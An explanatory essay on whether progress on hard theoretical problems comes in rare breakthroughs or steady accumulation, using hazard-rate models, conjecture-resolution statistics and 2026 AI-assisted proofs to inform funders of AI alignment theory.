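# Does theoretical progress come in rare breakthroughs or steady accumulation?

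## What the question asks and why it matters to research planners

Progress on hard theoretical problems follows at least two patterns. Many small results can accumulate until a solution is within reach, or a field can seem to make little progress for years before one large advance changes it. Historians, philosophers and economists disagree about which pattern is more common, and the disagreement matters to anyone who funds research before knowing whether it will work.

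Suppose a foundation has paid a group of researchers for five years to do theoretical work on the safety of advanced AI. They have written papers and dropped some bad ideas, but the problem they set out to solve is still open, and the foundation has to renew the grant or end it. Whether the work has failed depends partly on how theoretical progress happens. If solutions come from steady accumulation, the group should have some solid results after five years, but if they depend on a rare insight, most good groups would have none by now either.

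Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Say the foundation began with even odds that the group's line of research was sound, and that an unsound line yields nothing at all. Suppose a sound line has a 5% chance each year of producing the full solution and produces nothing before then. It stays silent for five years with probability 0.95⁵, about 77%, so five silent years lower the foundation's confidence only from 50% to about 44%. Now suppose instead that a sound line has a 50% chance each year of producing a solid partial result, such as a special case of the full theorem. Five years without one have probability 0.5⁵, about 3%, and confidence drops to about 3% as well. (Real unsound lines do turn out respectable-looking papers, which makes the evidence murkier.)

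Funders face this choice and have leaned different ways. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, issued a call for proposals in technical AI safety, *TAIS RFP* (2025), that covered 21 research areas and set a high bar for foundational work on agency and intelligence. The funder explained that this topic had long had an appeal "out of proportion to its tractability", and conceded that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund of over £15 million whose areas include information theory. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

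Neither funder can be very sure of its judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically. One of its historical examples is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in without good evidence. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could test the idea, but a funder of alignment theory can rarely count on such a test.

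### Conceptual alignment research

In conceptual alignment research, researchers develop the definitions, theory and arguments that people would need to make advanced AI do what they intend. This work differs from experiments on existing models. One question is what makes a system an agent (something that pursues goals) and how an observer could identify the agents in a complicated environment. Another is which superintelligent minds would be reflectively stable, meaning they would keep their goals after examining and rewriting themselves.

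adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, proposed the division between this work and applied work, which tests ideas by experiment, and argued that success at either one alone would fall short. The same post points to a practical difficulty: machine-learning conferences almost never publish the conceptual kind. A funder who counts conference papers will therefore undercount it.

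In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from other research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to change a measured number, and anyone can see whether it changed. In sciences such as physics, researchers can check one another's work with experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research allows neither kind of check at the time someone has to judge it, so people can only think and argue about it. By this test, Einstein's relativity is not conceptual research, however large the conceptual leap, because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. Some of Carlsmith's own examples of conceptual research, including attempts to formalise agency, contain theorems. Mathematicians can check those theorems, but no proof settles whether the definitions describe what matters.

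### Three senses of "lumpy"

The economist Robin Hanson calls progress lumpy when it arrives in fewer and larger packages than usual. That description combines several properties that can occur separately. Progress is lumpy in time when long gaps separate the advances, in size when a few results account for most of the value, and in people when a few researchers produce most of that value.

A hypothetical field of twelve researchers produces one result a year for twelve years. Eleven of the results are worth one point each, and each has a different author. All twelve researchers prove the remaining result together in year seven, and it is worth 39 points. This field is smooth in time, since every year brings a result, and smooth in people, since the twelve share the credit almost evenly. But it is very lumpy in size, since one result supplies 39 of the 50 points, or 78%.

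If the twelfth researcher, who had no small result, had instead proved the large one alone, one person would account for 78% of the value, and the field would be lumpy in people too. An observer who ignored one-point results would see a single advance in twelve years and call the field lumpy in time as well.

A planner needs to know which sense of "rare breakthroughs" is meant. Long gaps between breakthroughs affect how long to wait for one. If a few results account for most of the value, the typical project is a poor guide to what a whole portfolio will yield, and a funder with only two or three projects will probably miss the large result. If a few people produce most of the breakthroughs, which researchers are funded matters more than how many.

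### What to count

The observer who ignored small results had changed the measure, which changed the shape of the history. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the first atomic bomb as a real example. Its makers achieved many small improvements, but none produced a working bomb by itself, so the greatest yield of any nuclear device stayed at zero until it jumped to about 22 kilotons of TNT. The history would look much more gradual if measured by the technical problems that physicists and engineers solved along the way.

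The simplest measure of progress in theoretical research is the number of problems solved. Each problem counts as either zero or one, so every solution looks like a sudden breakthrough, even when it follows a century of partial results.

Numerical records show progress in finer detail. A record is the best value anyone has reached on some scale, such as the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tracked records in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. The data covered over 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. All nine domains had long plateaus and short bursts of new records. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be.

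This is good but limited evidence of lumpiness in time. Yin and Wang measured waits in attempts, but a funder would care about years. They also counted every new record equally, however small the improvement, so the counts cannot show whether a few records accounted for most of the total improvement. Postdoctoral researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, who studied elite marathon running for *On the Records* (2017), found that records can hide much more than that.

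The remaining measure is understanding. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that solving problems, building theories and understanding them used to advance together, so progress in one indicated progress in the others, but that AI may change this. He divides problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and incorporating it into the standard theory that students learn. Tao considers the last stage the slowest and the most valuable. A proof can therefore appear suddenly but take a long time to become part of the standard theory.

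The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, is now the starkest example. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the proof runs to millions of lines of code and that Alpöge released no paper to explain it in ordinary language. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The proof is about as large an advance as mathematics can offer if progress is measured by problems solved, but by the end of that month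 it had added little to mathematicians' understanding.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that an argument counts as a proof only if it is intelligible and gives people insight. Whether this one counts seems the wrong thing to dispute, since the theorem is proved. Their complaint that mathematicians have learned little from it doesn't depend on the new definition.

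Philosophers have a similar dispute about science in general. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, compares four accounts, on which science progresses when theories get closer to the truth, when they solve more problems, when knowledge accumulates, or when understanding grows. In the philosopher Larry Laudan's version of the problem-solving account, a field can also advance by recognising that one of its problems was never a real problem. This matters for alignment theory because showing that a question about agency is badly posed may be a research group's most useful work in five years, even though it wouldn't ordinarily count as solving a problem.

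### The two views at their strongest

On the breakthrough view, a foundational problem stays open because the field lacks the concepts to state it properly. Results in the wrong terms do not add up to an answer, however many people produce them. The field needs what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm shift, a change in its basic concepts and methods. Some alignment researchers see their own field this way. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short forum post, recounts a conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that the field is perhaps three paradigms away from the right one. If he is right, a funder who insists on yearly results will get them from people working in terms the field will later drop.

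Hanson takes the opposite view of innovation in general. He writes that the research literature clearly shows that most of the value usually lies in many small innovations, with nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. On this view, large discoveries mislead people because they are memorable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and then played better than its predecessors, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. His reply weakens arguments based on a handful of famous breakthroughs, but it does less to show that foundational problems behave like innovation at large, where much of the value comes from making existing products a little better.

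In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Krauss uses historical data to argue against Kuhn. He examined more than 750 major discoveries, including every discovery that won a Nobel Prize, and found that scientists had abandoned only 1% of them and had not completely abandoned any major field or any major method shared by several fields. This supports the incremental view less than it seems to, because a field could keep every discovery it made and still owe most of its progress to five very large ones.

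### How small results might bring about large ones

Both views could be partly right if incremental work helps to cause paradigm shifts. The AI researcher Leo Gao listed five possible relations between the two in *Historical investigation on the relation between incremental improvements and paradigm shifts*, a proposal for a study of past science:

1. Incremental work has almost no effect on when paradigm shifts happen. Funders can recognise it from the start as low in both risk and reward, and could stop paying for it without delaying anything.
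2. Incremental work draws attention and money to the field, and some of the money reaches people who are attempting a paradigm shift. Paying those people directly would bring the same shifts at the same time.
3. Incremental work keeps cautious funders from leaving. Researchers spend part of their time on results that funders can recognise, in order to go on with the long shot.
4. Most paradigm shifts start as attempts at an incremental improvement that happen to uncover something deeper. Nobody can easily tell beforehand which projects will do so.
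5. Most paradigm shifts cannot happen until incremental work has laid the foundation, however hard people look for the shift itself.

More than one of these can be true at once, and different ones may be true in different fields, but they lead to very different budgets. If small results merely attract money or reassure funders, a patient funder with good judgement could skip them and back the long shots. If deep discoveries come by accident out of ordinary projects, it is better to fund many ordinary projects and stop asking applicants to promise breakthroughs. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, takes that position on whether research will prove ground-breaking or incremental: "We'll find out when it's done." If small results lay the foundations for deep ones, money for the last step is wasted until the earlier steps are complete.

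Yin and Wang explain their plateaus and bursts with a model in which each attempt is either a radical reset, which redraws every component of a solution at random, or a refinement, which tries to improve one component of the best solution so far. After success on one component, the search moves to the next, where there is fresh room for improvement, so records come in clusters. The number of records after *n* attempts grows only as ln *n* with resets alone, but roughly as *n*/ln *n* with any fixed share of refinements. Ignoring constant factors, a million attempts would produce about 14 records in the first case and about 72,000 in the second.

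So a field that tried only long shots would set very few records, at least on tasks with a score, which most conceptual alignment research lacks. But planners can't use the model to choose the right mix of long shots and refinements, because its main predictions are the same for any share of refinements above zero, including 100%. A planner who sees plateaus and bursts in a field's past therefore can't infer how much radical work went into it, or whether there was any.

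## Four models of how a hard problem gets solved

A foundational problem is usually solved once, unlike the records in Yin and Wang's data, which a field can break many times. Funders want to know when the solution is likely to come and what signs of progress to expect before then. Both depend on whether the solution requires a single insight, a chain of steps, an amount of effort that nobody can guess, or several separate ideas that must all exist first. Each possibility has a simple mathematical model.

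### One breakthrough at a constant rate

In the simplest model, one insight solves the problem and the chance of finding it is the same every year. Failed attempts teach researchers nothing, so a problem that has been open for fifty years is no closer to its solution than one that somebody posed last week. If the hazard rate is λ, the probability of a solution within *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

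and the average wait is 1/λ years. For an average wait of 20 years, λ is 0.05. The probability of a solution within five years is then 22%, and within 40 years it is 86%. Half of all such problems would fall within about 14 years, but roughly one in seven would still be open after 40.

Statisticians call this exponential distribution memoryless. After 40 years of failure, the expected further wait is still 20 years, as it was at the start. A funder would see failed attempts and then a solution, with no intermediate progress that made the solution more likely. This is the purest form of the breakthrough view, but more researchers would still help. If each has an independent chance of finding the insight, doubling their number would halve the average wait.

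### Several steps in sequence

Now suppose the solution takes four steps, and nobody can start one before finishing the step before it. Each step waits for its own insight, which comes at a constant rate μ. The total wait follows an Erlang distribution, the distribution of a sum of equal exponential waits:

P = 1 − e^(−μt) × (1 + μt + (μt)²/2 + (μt)³/6)

If each step takes five years on average, μ is 0.2 and the average total is again 20 years. But the chance of a solution within five years drops from 22% for a single breakthrough to 1.9%, because all four steps would have to be finished in that time. The chance within 40 years rises from 86% to 96%, because very long waits are rarer.

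The hazard rate now rises over time, from zero at the start to about 1.3% a year after five years, 9% after 20 and 13.5% after 40. Those figures are for an outsider who knows only that the problem is still open. Someone who can see the steps knows that there is no chance of an immediate solution until researchers finish the third step, and that there is then a 63% chance of a solution within five years. Partial results are therefore very informative in this model, provided that people can recognise which results are steps.

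Economists have used both models to study firms racing for a patent. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, pointed out that the chain only partly escapes the memorylessness of the single breakthrough, since past work on an unfinished step still counts for nothing. He proposed a hazard rate with two parts:

hazard rate = λu + γz^ψ

Here *u* is current effort and *z* is the stock of knowledge from past effort, which grows with new work and decays at a rate δ as people forget things or leave. The constant λ sets how much current effort matters, γ sets how much past knowledge matters, and ψ sets how quickly the benefit of knowledge grows. If γ is zero, this is the single-breakthrough model. If effort stays constant, the stock of knowledge levels off at *u*/δ, where new learning only replaces what the group loses, so the chance of success rises at first and then flattens.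 Doraszelski had companies in mind, but decay seems at least as relevant to a small theoretical field, where two or three departures can remove much of what anyone knows about a line of research.

All of this assumes the rates are known. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, considered firms that don't know how hard their project is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, the news is bad for a firm because the rival is now ahead, but also good because the project may be easier than expected. For a charitable funder who doesn't care which group solves the problem, the news is only good.

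### Unknown difficulty

For many research problems, nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution will take. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt built a model for such problems in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His examples include proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) and writing down a concrete description of human values.

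He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. Researchers solve it completely once they have put in *D* units of effort, and not at all before that. Since they don't know *D* even to within a factor of ten, he suggests a log-uniform prior, which means starting with equal probability on every doubling of effort between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is then

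P = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to this chance, a pattern known as logarithmic returns.

Suppose a problem could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years to solve. That range spans about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling starts with about a 7.5% chance of containing the solution. If researchers have already spent 1,000 person-years without success, that rules out half of the original probability, so the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises to ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15%. If those 1,000 person-years also fail, the following 1,000 have only about a 10% chance, because they increase the total by only half.

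The estimate is fairly insensitive to the upper limit. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million person-years only halves the 15% to 7.5%. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that a funder can go much further wrong by relying on a single best guess of the difficulty. Suppose the rest of the world will put in 1,000 person-years, a foundation could pay for another 1,000, and its best guess of the difficulty is 1,500. The foundation's money then seems to decide whether the problem gets solved. With the full range from 10 to 100,000, the money has only a 7.5% chance of making the difference. The post recommends "a kind of moderate fatalism" about such problems, in which people accept that they probably won't make the difference but may still find the small chance worth the effort.

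A log-uniform prior needs an upper limit. People who would rather not choose one can use the Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution that gives every further doubling the same chance of success, however many have failed. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used it to model the wait until people have a clear idea of how much work remains before human-level AI. They concluded that it favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would, because it puts more of the probability close to the present.

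A problem of unknown difficulty can also look just like one that needs a single breakthrough. Cotton-Barratt showed that if effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, the yearly chance of success, as estimated today, stays constant until effort reaches the upper limit. If total effort grows by 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years, so a 15% chance per doubling becomes roughly 1.5% a year. If difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, the match is exact, and the wait in years follows an exponential distribution. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* interprets the history of mathematics this way: mathematicians prove a roughly constant share of open conjectures each year, but the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, so each successive proof has taken more work.

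Logarithmic returns can describe a whole field as well as one problem. Cotton-Barratt imagines 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of effort, and each of the others is 5% harder than the one before it. If researchers divide their effort equally among the problems still open, they solve 16 with the first 200 units, 58 by 1,000 units and 81 by 2,000. Although each problem yields nothing until it is solved, the field's total rises smoothly, with diminishing returns. The argument requires that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than the next biggest. The breakthrough view holds that foundational research has such discoveries, so the smooth curve is not an argument against it.

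### Where the log-uniform prior fails

The log-uniform prior is for reasoning from ignorance, and people should drop it when they know something about the problem's structure. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the COVID-19 vaccine as an example. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of producing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Knowledge can also set an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. If researchers already have a slow, repetitive method that will certainly work after 100,000 units of effort, a large share of the probability belongs at that point, and the returns there are far better than logarithmic.

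The basic formula ignores the fact that some problems have no solution. In the example above, it makes success certain in the next doubling after 50,000 person-years of failure, only because the range ends at 100,000. A better version of the model reserves some probability for a problem that no amount of effort in the range would solve. If that probability is 20% at the outset, the chance of success in the next doubling after 1,000 person-years of failure is 10% instead of 15%.

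A problem may also be solvable in principle when nobody has any idea how to attack it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said this was why he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on teleportation or antigravity. Doubling the number of people on such a problem does very little, and the useful work may be in a field nobody has connected with it yet. Some alignment researchers think alignment is in roughly this state. If they are right, the log-uniform prior overstates the value of more funding.

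*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* critiques rough calculations that rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. It adds that funders pay for particular approaches, and an approach may solve only a small part of a problem however much money it gets. Its author doubts, for instance, that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. A planner who applies an estimate of the whole problem's difficulty to one line of research will overestimate what that research can do.

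Even the shape of the curve is in dispute. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of effort halves each time total effort doubles. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that funding opportunities follow a Pareto distribution and derives a more general family of curves. It notes that Open Philanthropy used one of these curves to model a charity evaluator's returns. On that curve, the value of an extra unit falls by only about 23% per doubling. Cotton-Barratt commented that he still felt drawn to the log-uniform model for important research breakthroughs, but thought a Pareto distribution might suit opportunities to fund research, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund.

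### Prerequisites that arrive separately

In the remaining model, a solution needs five ideas, and these can arrive in any order, perhaps from people who have never heard of the problem. Once all five exist, someone puts them together and solves it. If each idea exists with probability *q*, independently of the others, then all five exist with probability *q*⁵, which is about 3% when *q* is 0.5 and 59% when *q* is 0.9.

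If each missing idea has an even chance of arriving in any ten-year period, *q* reaches 0.5 after ten years and 0.9 after about 33. Over those 23 years the expected number of ideas in place rises from 2.5 to 4.5, which is less than double, while the chance of a solution rises nineteenfold. The ideas arrive more and more slowly because fewer are still missing. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) has a similar curve for discovery in general, in which the share of findable things already found rises fast at first and then levels off towards 100%.

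Those decades look like steady accumulation if we count ideas, but like no progress followed by a sudden breakthrough if we count only solutions. The suddenness of a solution is therefore not enough to decide between the breakthrough view and the incremental one.

The last idea found will also tend to look special. If all five ideas are equally hard to find and finding all five takes 20 years on average, the first takes an average of 1.8 years, and the gap between the fourth and the fifth averages 8.8 years. A historian could easily mistake the person who found the last idea for the only one who made real progress.

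Waiting times don't reveal much about which kind of accumulation took place. With the average wait set at 20 years in each case, the chain of four steps and the five separate ideas give almost identical probabilities:

| Chance of a solution within | One breakthrough | Four steps in sequence | Five separate ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 10 years | 39% | 14% | 15% |
| 20 years | 63% | 57% | 58% |
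| 40 years | 86% | 96% | 95% |

A planner would still want to know which of the two applies, because people can search for separate ideas at the same time but have to work through a chain of steps in order.

Near-simultaneous discoveries are a better clue. If two groups each have a constant 2.5% chance of a breakthrough per year, and the second keeps working independently after the first succeeds, it has only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding within the next year. But if a solution needs only one more idea, publishing that idea puts the solution within reach of every group at once.

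Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for such multiple discoveries in large-scale citation data. They measured how far each paper displaced its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles, and treated papers that independently displaced the same reference as multiple discoveries. They concluded that breakthroughs are exceptionally rare but inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. This is only moderate evidence that breakthroughs depend more on prerequisites than on isolated insight, because two papers can displace the same reference without having found the same thing, and the shared reference may have been the large breakthrough that made both possible.

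### Telling the models apart

Yin and Wang found that a long stall tends to be followed by another long wait. This fits unknown difficulty better than a constant rate, under which a stall would not help predict the next wait. They also found that the spread in record counts among tasks within one domain grew about as fast as the average count, so a domain's average is a poor forecast for any single task in it.

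But mixing easy and hard problems can produce some of the same patterns. If half the problems in a collection have a hazard rate of 20% a year and the other half 1%, the rate for the whole collection starts at 10.5%. After 20 years it has dropped to 1.4% because almost all the easy problems have been solved, even though no individual problem became harder. Anyone looking for a falling hazard rate in a list of famous problems has to allow for this effect and for growth in the number of people working on them.

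The most useful evidence is therefore the detailed history of each problem, especially what researchers already had when they solved it. The table assumes constant yearly effort.

| Evidence | One breakthrough | Steps in sequence | Unknown difficulty | Separate prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate as the years pass | Constant | Rises from zero | Falls, until effort nears the upper limit | Rises from zero |
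| Expected further wait after a long silence | The same as at the start | Shorter | Usually longer | Shorter |
| Partial results before the solution | None that help | Each needs the one before it | No prediction | Several that don't need one another |
| Separate groups finishing within months of each other | Rare | More likely if all of them know the earlier steps | No prediction | Common once the last idea is public |
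| What the solution uses | One new idea | The last link added to a chain of earlier results | No prediction | Older ideas from several places and a recent one |

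## Statistics on waiting times and on the size of contributions

The hazard rate, which is the chance that a still-unsolved problem will be solved in a given year, should stay constant if single breakthroughs solve hard problems and rise over the years if solutions need several steps or ideas. Two groups have estimated this rate for famous mathematical conjectures. Both found that a constant rate fits, but they had too little data to rule out most alternatives.

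### How long famous conjectures stay open

In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and, if solved, resolved. It updated the list in 2020. The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that also uses unfinished cases. If 40 conjectures have been open for at least 50 years and mathematicians solve one of them in its 51st year, the estimated share still open falls by one-fortieth. An unsolved conjecture posed 30 years ago counts towards the first 30 years and then drops out of the calculation. Bergal (2020) reported in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely.

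In the magazine New Scientist, Arbesman and Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Hisano and Sornette (2012) tried to improve on this estimate in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, using 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012. They simulated histories in which the number of new conjectures grew by 2% a year and each conjecture had a random waiting time, then compared the results with the real list. They could not reject a constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, which would mean that an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being solved in any given year.

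The two results are easier to compare in the same unit. A half-life equals ln 2 divided by the hazard rate, so 117 years corresponds to a rate of 0.0059 a year and an average wait of 169 years. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 a year corresponds to a half-life of 69 years and an average wait of 100 years.

Most of the gap probably comes from the methods. Bergal fitted the curve to the logarithm of the share still open, which gives the few conjectures that stayed open for centuries a lot of influence. Hisano and Sornette's rate depends on how fast they assumed the number of conjectures was growing. With a constant hazard rate λ and new conjectures growing at a rate *a*, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at

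solved / open = λ / a

The analysis excludes waits shorter than 20 years, which leaves 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. With a growth rate *a* of 2%, the rate λ is 0.0105. If the true growth rate were 1.1%, the same counts would give almost exactly Bergal's rate. Including the shorter waits changes the counts to 60 solved and 84 open, and raises λ to about 0.014.

A constant rate was also not the only one that fitted. Hisano and Sornette tried a lognormal distribution, under which the hazard rate rises at first and falls later, and found no significant difference in fit. The choice matters a great deal over the length of a grant:

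| Chance of a solution within | Bergal, constant rate | Hisano and Sornette, constant rate | Hisano and Sornette, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.9% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 20 years | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| 100 years | 45% | 63% | 63% |
| 300 years | 83% | 95% | 89% |

Hisano and Sornette's two curves agree at 100 years but differ by a factor of three at five years, where they had excluded the data. Even if conjectures were solved at a constant rate, that would not show that single breakthroughs solve them, because a problem of unknown difficulty has the same constant rate if the effort spent on it grows steadily.

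Hisano and Sornette put the chance that P versus NP, which is still open, would be solved by 2024 at 41%. A constant rate of 1% a year gives the same figure for the 53 years from 1971, when the computer scientist Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. In a memoryless model, past years without a solution don't affect the chance of a later one, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was only about 11%, or a little more if the number of mathematicians kept growing.

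### What the lists leave out

A conjecture usually has to stay unsolved for a while before it becomes famous enough for Wikipedia. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had solved within a few years or decades. Adding them would shorten the typical wait. Bergal noted that people may also remember an old conjecture better if somebody eventually solved it, which would create a bias in the opposite direction by making old conjectures look easier than they were. Nobody knows the size of either effect.

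Leaving out open problems distorts estimates of waiting times more. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960. The median wait for a proof was 33 years, less than half of Hisano and Sornette's half-life. The list excludes conjectures that are still open, so it can't show how long a typical conjecture stays open.

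Kang and colleagues averaged the waits on the list for each year in which someone proved a conjecture. They found no significant trend across the 32 averages and concluded that mathematicians have been acquiring knowledge at a steady pace. This is weak evidence, because the waits range from two years to 387 years (for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres), and so much variation would make a moderate trend hard to detect.

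The number of mathematicians grew too. Hisano and Sornette had no good count of them, so they used world population, which grew by about 1.8% a year over the period they studied. The number of new conjectures on their list grew at nearly the same pace, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may have stayed roughly the same. In that case, a constant hazard rate is weak evidence of how a conjecture's chance of being solved would change if twice as many people worked on it. The number of solutions grew faster, by about 3.5% a year. A rising hazard rate could explain this, but so could a tendency to remember recent solutions better than older ones.

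Bergal suggested that the waiting times for conjectures could help people estimate how long theoretical problems in AI will take, to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones. But the wait for a conjecture is measured only from when somebody states it precisely, so it leaves out the time spent finding the right statement. For many foundational problems, including the question of what makes a system an agent, finding the right statement is much of the work.

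### What the solutions of 2026 change

The question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* on the prediction market Manifold is a good test of the old rates because it preserves the list of conjectures that Wikipedia counted as open on 1 August 2025. At the old rates, mathematicians should have solved between one and two of them by early December 2026.

They solved at least four, with a lot of help from AI. Lech Mazur proved Sendov's conjecture, about the roots of polynomials, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. In July an AI model showed that the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is false in three or more dimensions (Fortune, 2026), though it is still open in two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and on 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional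 spaces. The chance of four or more solutions in that time would be about 2% at Bergal's rate and 10% at Hisano and Sornette's. That is surprising, but this list alone does not prove that the rate has changed.

Results on a much larger set of problems leave little doubt that the pace has risen. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. The proofs covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. At the old rates, mathematicians would solve three to five of those 500 a year and need 20 to 34 years to solve 90.

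The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Some of these problems may therefore have stayed open mainly because nobody with the right knowledge had seriously attempted them. Some of the solutions also made others easier. Quanta Magazine (2026) described an AI result that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. The model of separate prerequisites predicts such clusters when a missing idea becomes public.

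Adding the 2026 solutions to the old fits would barely change the estimated rate. Sixty solutions at a rate of 1% a year correspond to about 6,000 years of waiting, summed over all the conjectures. Four more solutions and another 170 or so years of waiting would raise the estimate only to 1.04%. This is a weakness of the method, which assumes that a conjecture's chance of being solved depends on how long it has been open and not on the calendar year. AI changed that chance for old and new conjectures at the same time. A forecaster now needs a separate rate for the period since AI models became good at research mathematics, and there is only about a year of data to estimate it.

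### Records and sudden jumps

Unlike waiting times, Yin and Wang's records can show how much progress came before a solution, at least for tasks with a score. Besides the plateaus and bursts, and the tendency of long waits to follow long stalls, they found that in all nine domains the number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts but more slowly than the number of attempts.

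Yin and Wang's model of resets and refinements also gives a formula for how the length of a stall affects the next wait. After *n* attempts, with *Q* attempts since the last record, the chance that the next record takes at least *w* more attempts is roughly

P = 1 / (1 + w/n) × 1 / (1 + w/Q)

For a task with 1,000 attempts so far, the chance of waiting at least another 100 attempts for the next record is about 30% if the last record came 50 attempts ago, and about 76% if it came 500 attempts ago. Under a constant rate, the two chances would be equal.

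One of the nine domains is labelled theoretical computer science, which sounds close to alignment theory, but its data come from 19 programming contests. People submitted 45,914 programs for NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Entrants tried to improve their scores on fixed tasks and did not have to prove theorems. The domain is therefore evidence about tuning algorithms, and much weaker evidence about how people find new concepts or proofs.

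The contests did allow a comparison between open and secret work, because early contests let everyone see the best programs at once, while later ones hid them for the first two days. Yin and Wang found that open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length. Once people can see the best solution, many can try to improve part of it. This supports publishing partial results early, though the comparison counts records and does not measure the size of the improvements.

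AI Impacts measured the size of technological advances directly by searching 37 trends for events that put a technology far ahead of its past rate of progress (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Ten events clearly gave at least one trend more than a century of progress, at its past rate, all at once. One was the first nuclear weapon. The power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT had risen from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 in 1945.

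On average, large jumps of this kind supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. Both figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain them. The other 86% did not all come from small steps, since the search also found five clear jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, and 48 less certain ones.

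Technology may be a misleading guide to theory. Some of the jumps happened because somebody decided to pay for an unusually large object. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but there was never enough demand to fill it. Nobody can get a theorem far ahead of its time just by paying for it. Grace also found that trends in products had about four times as many jumps as trends in technical measures, such as the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. If theory is more like the technical measures, the overall figures exaggerate how much of its progress comes in jumps.

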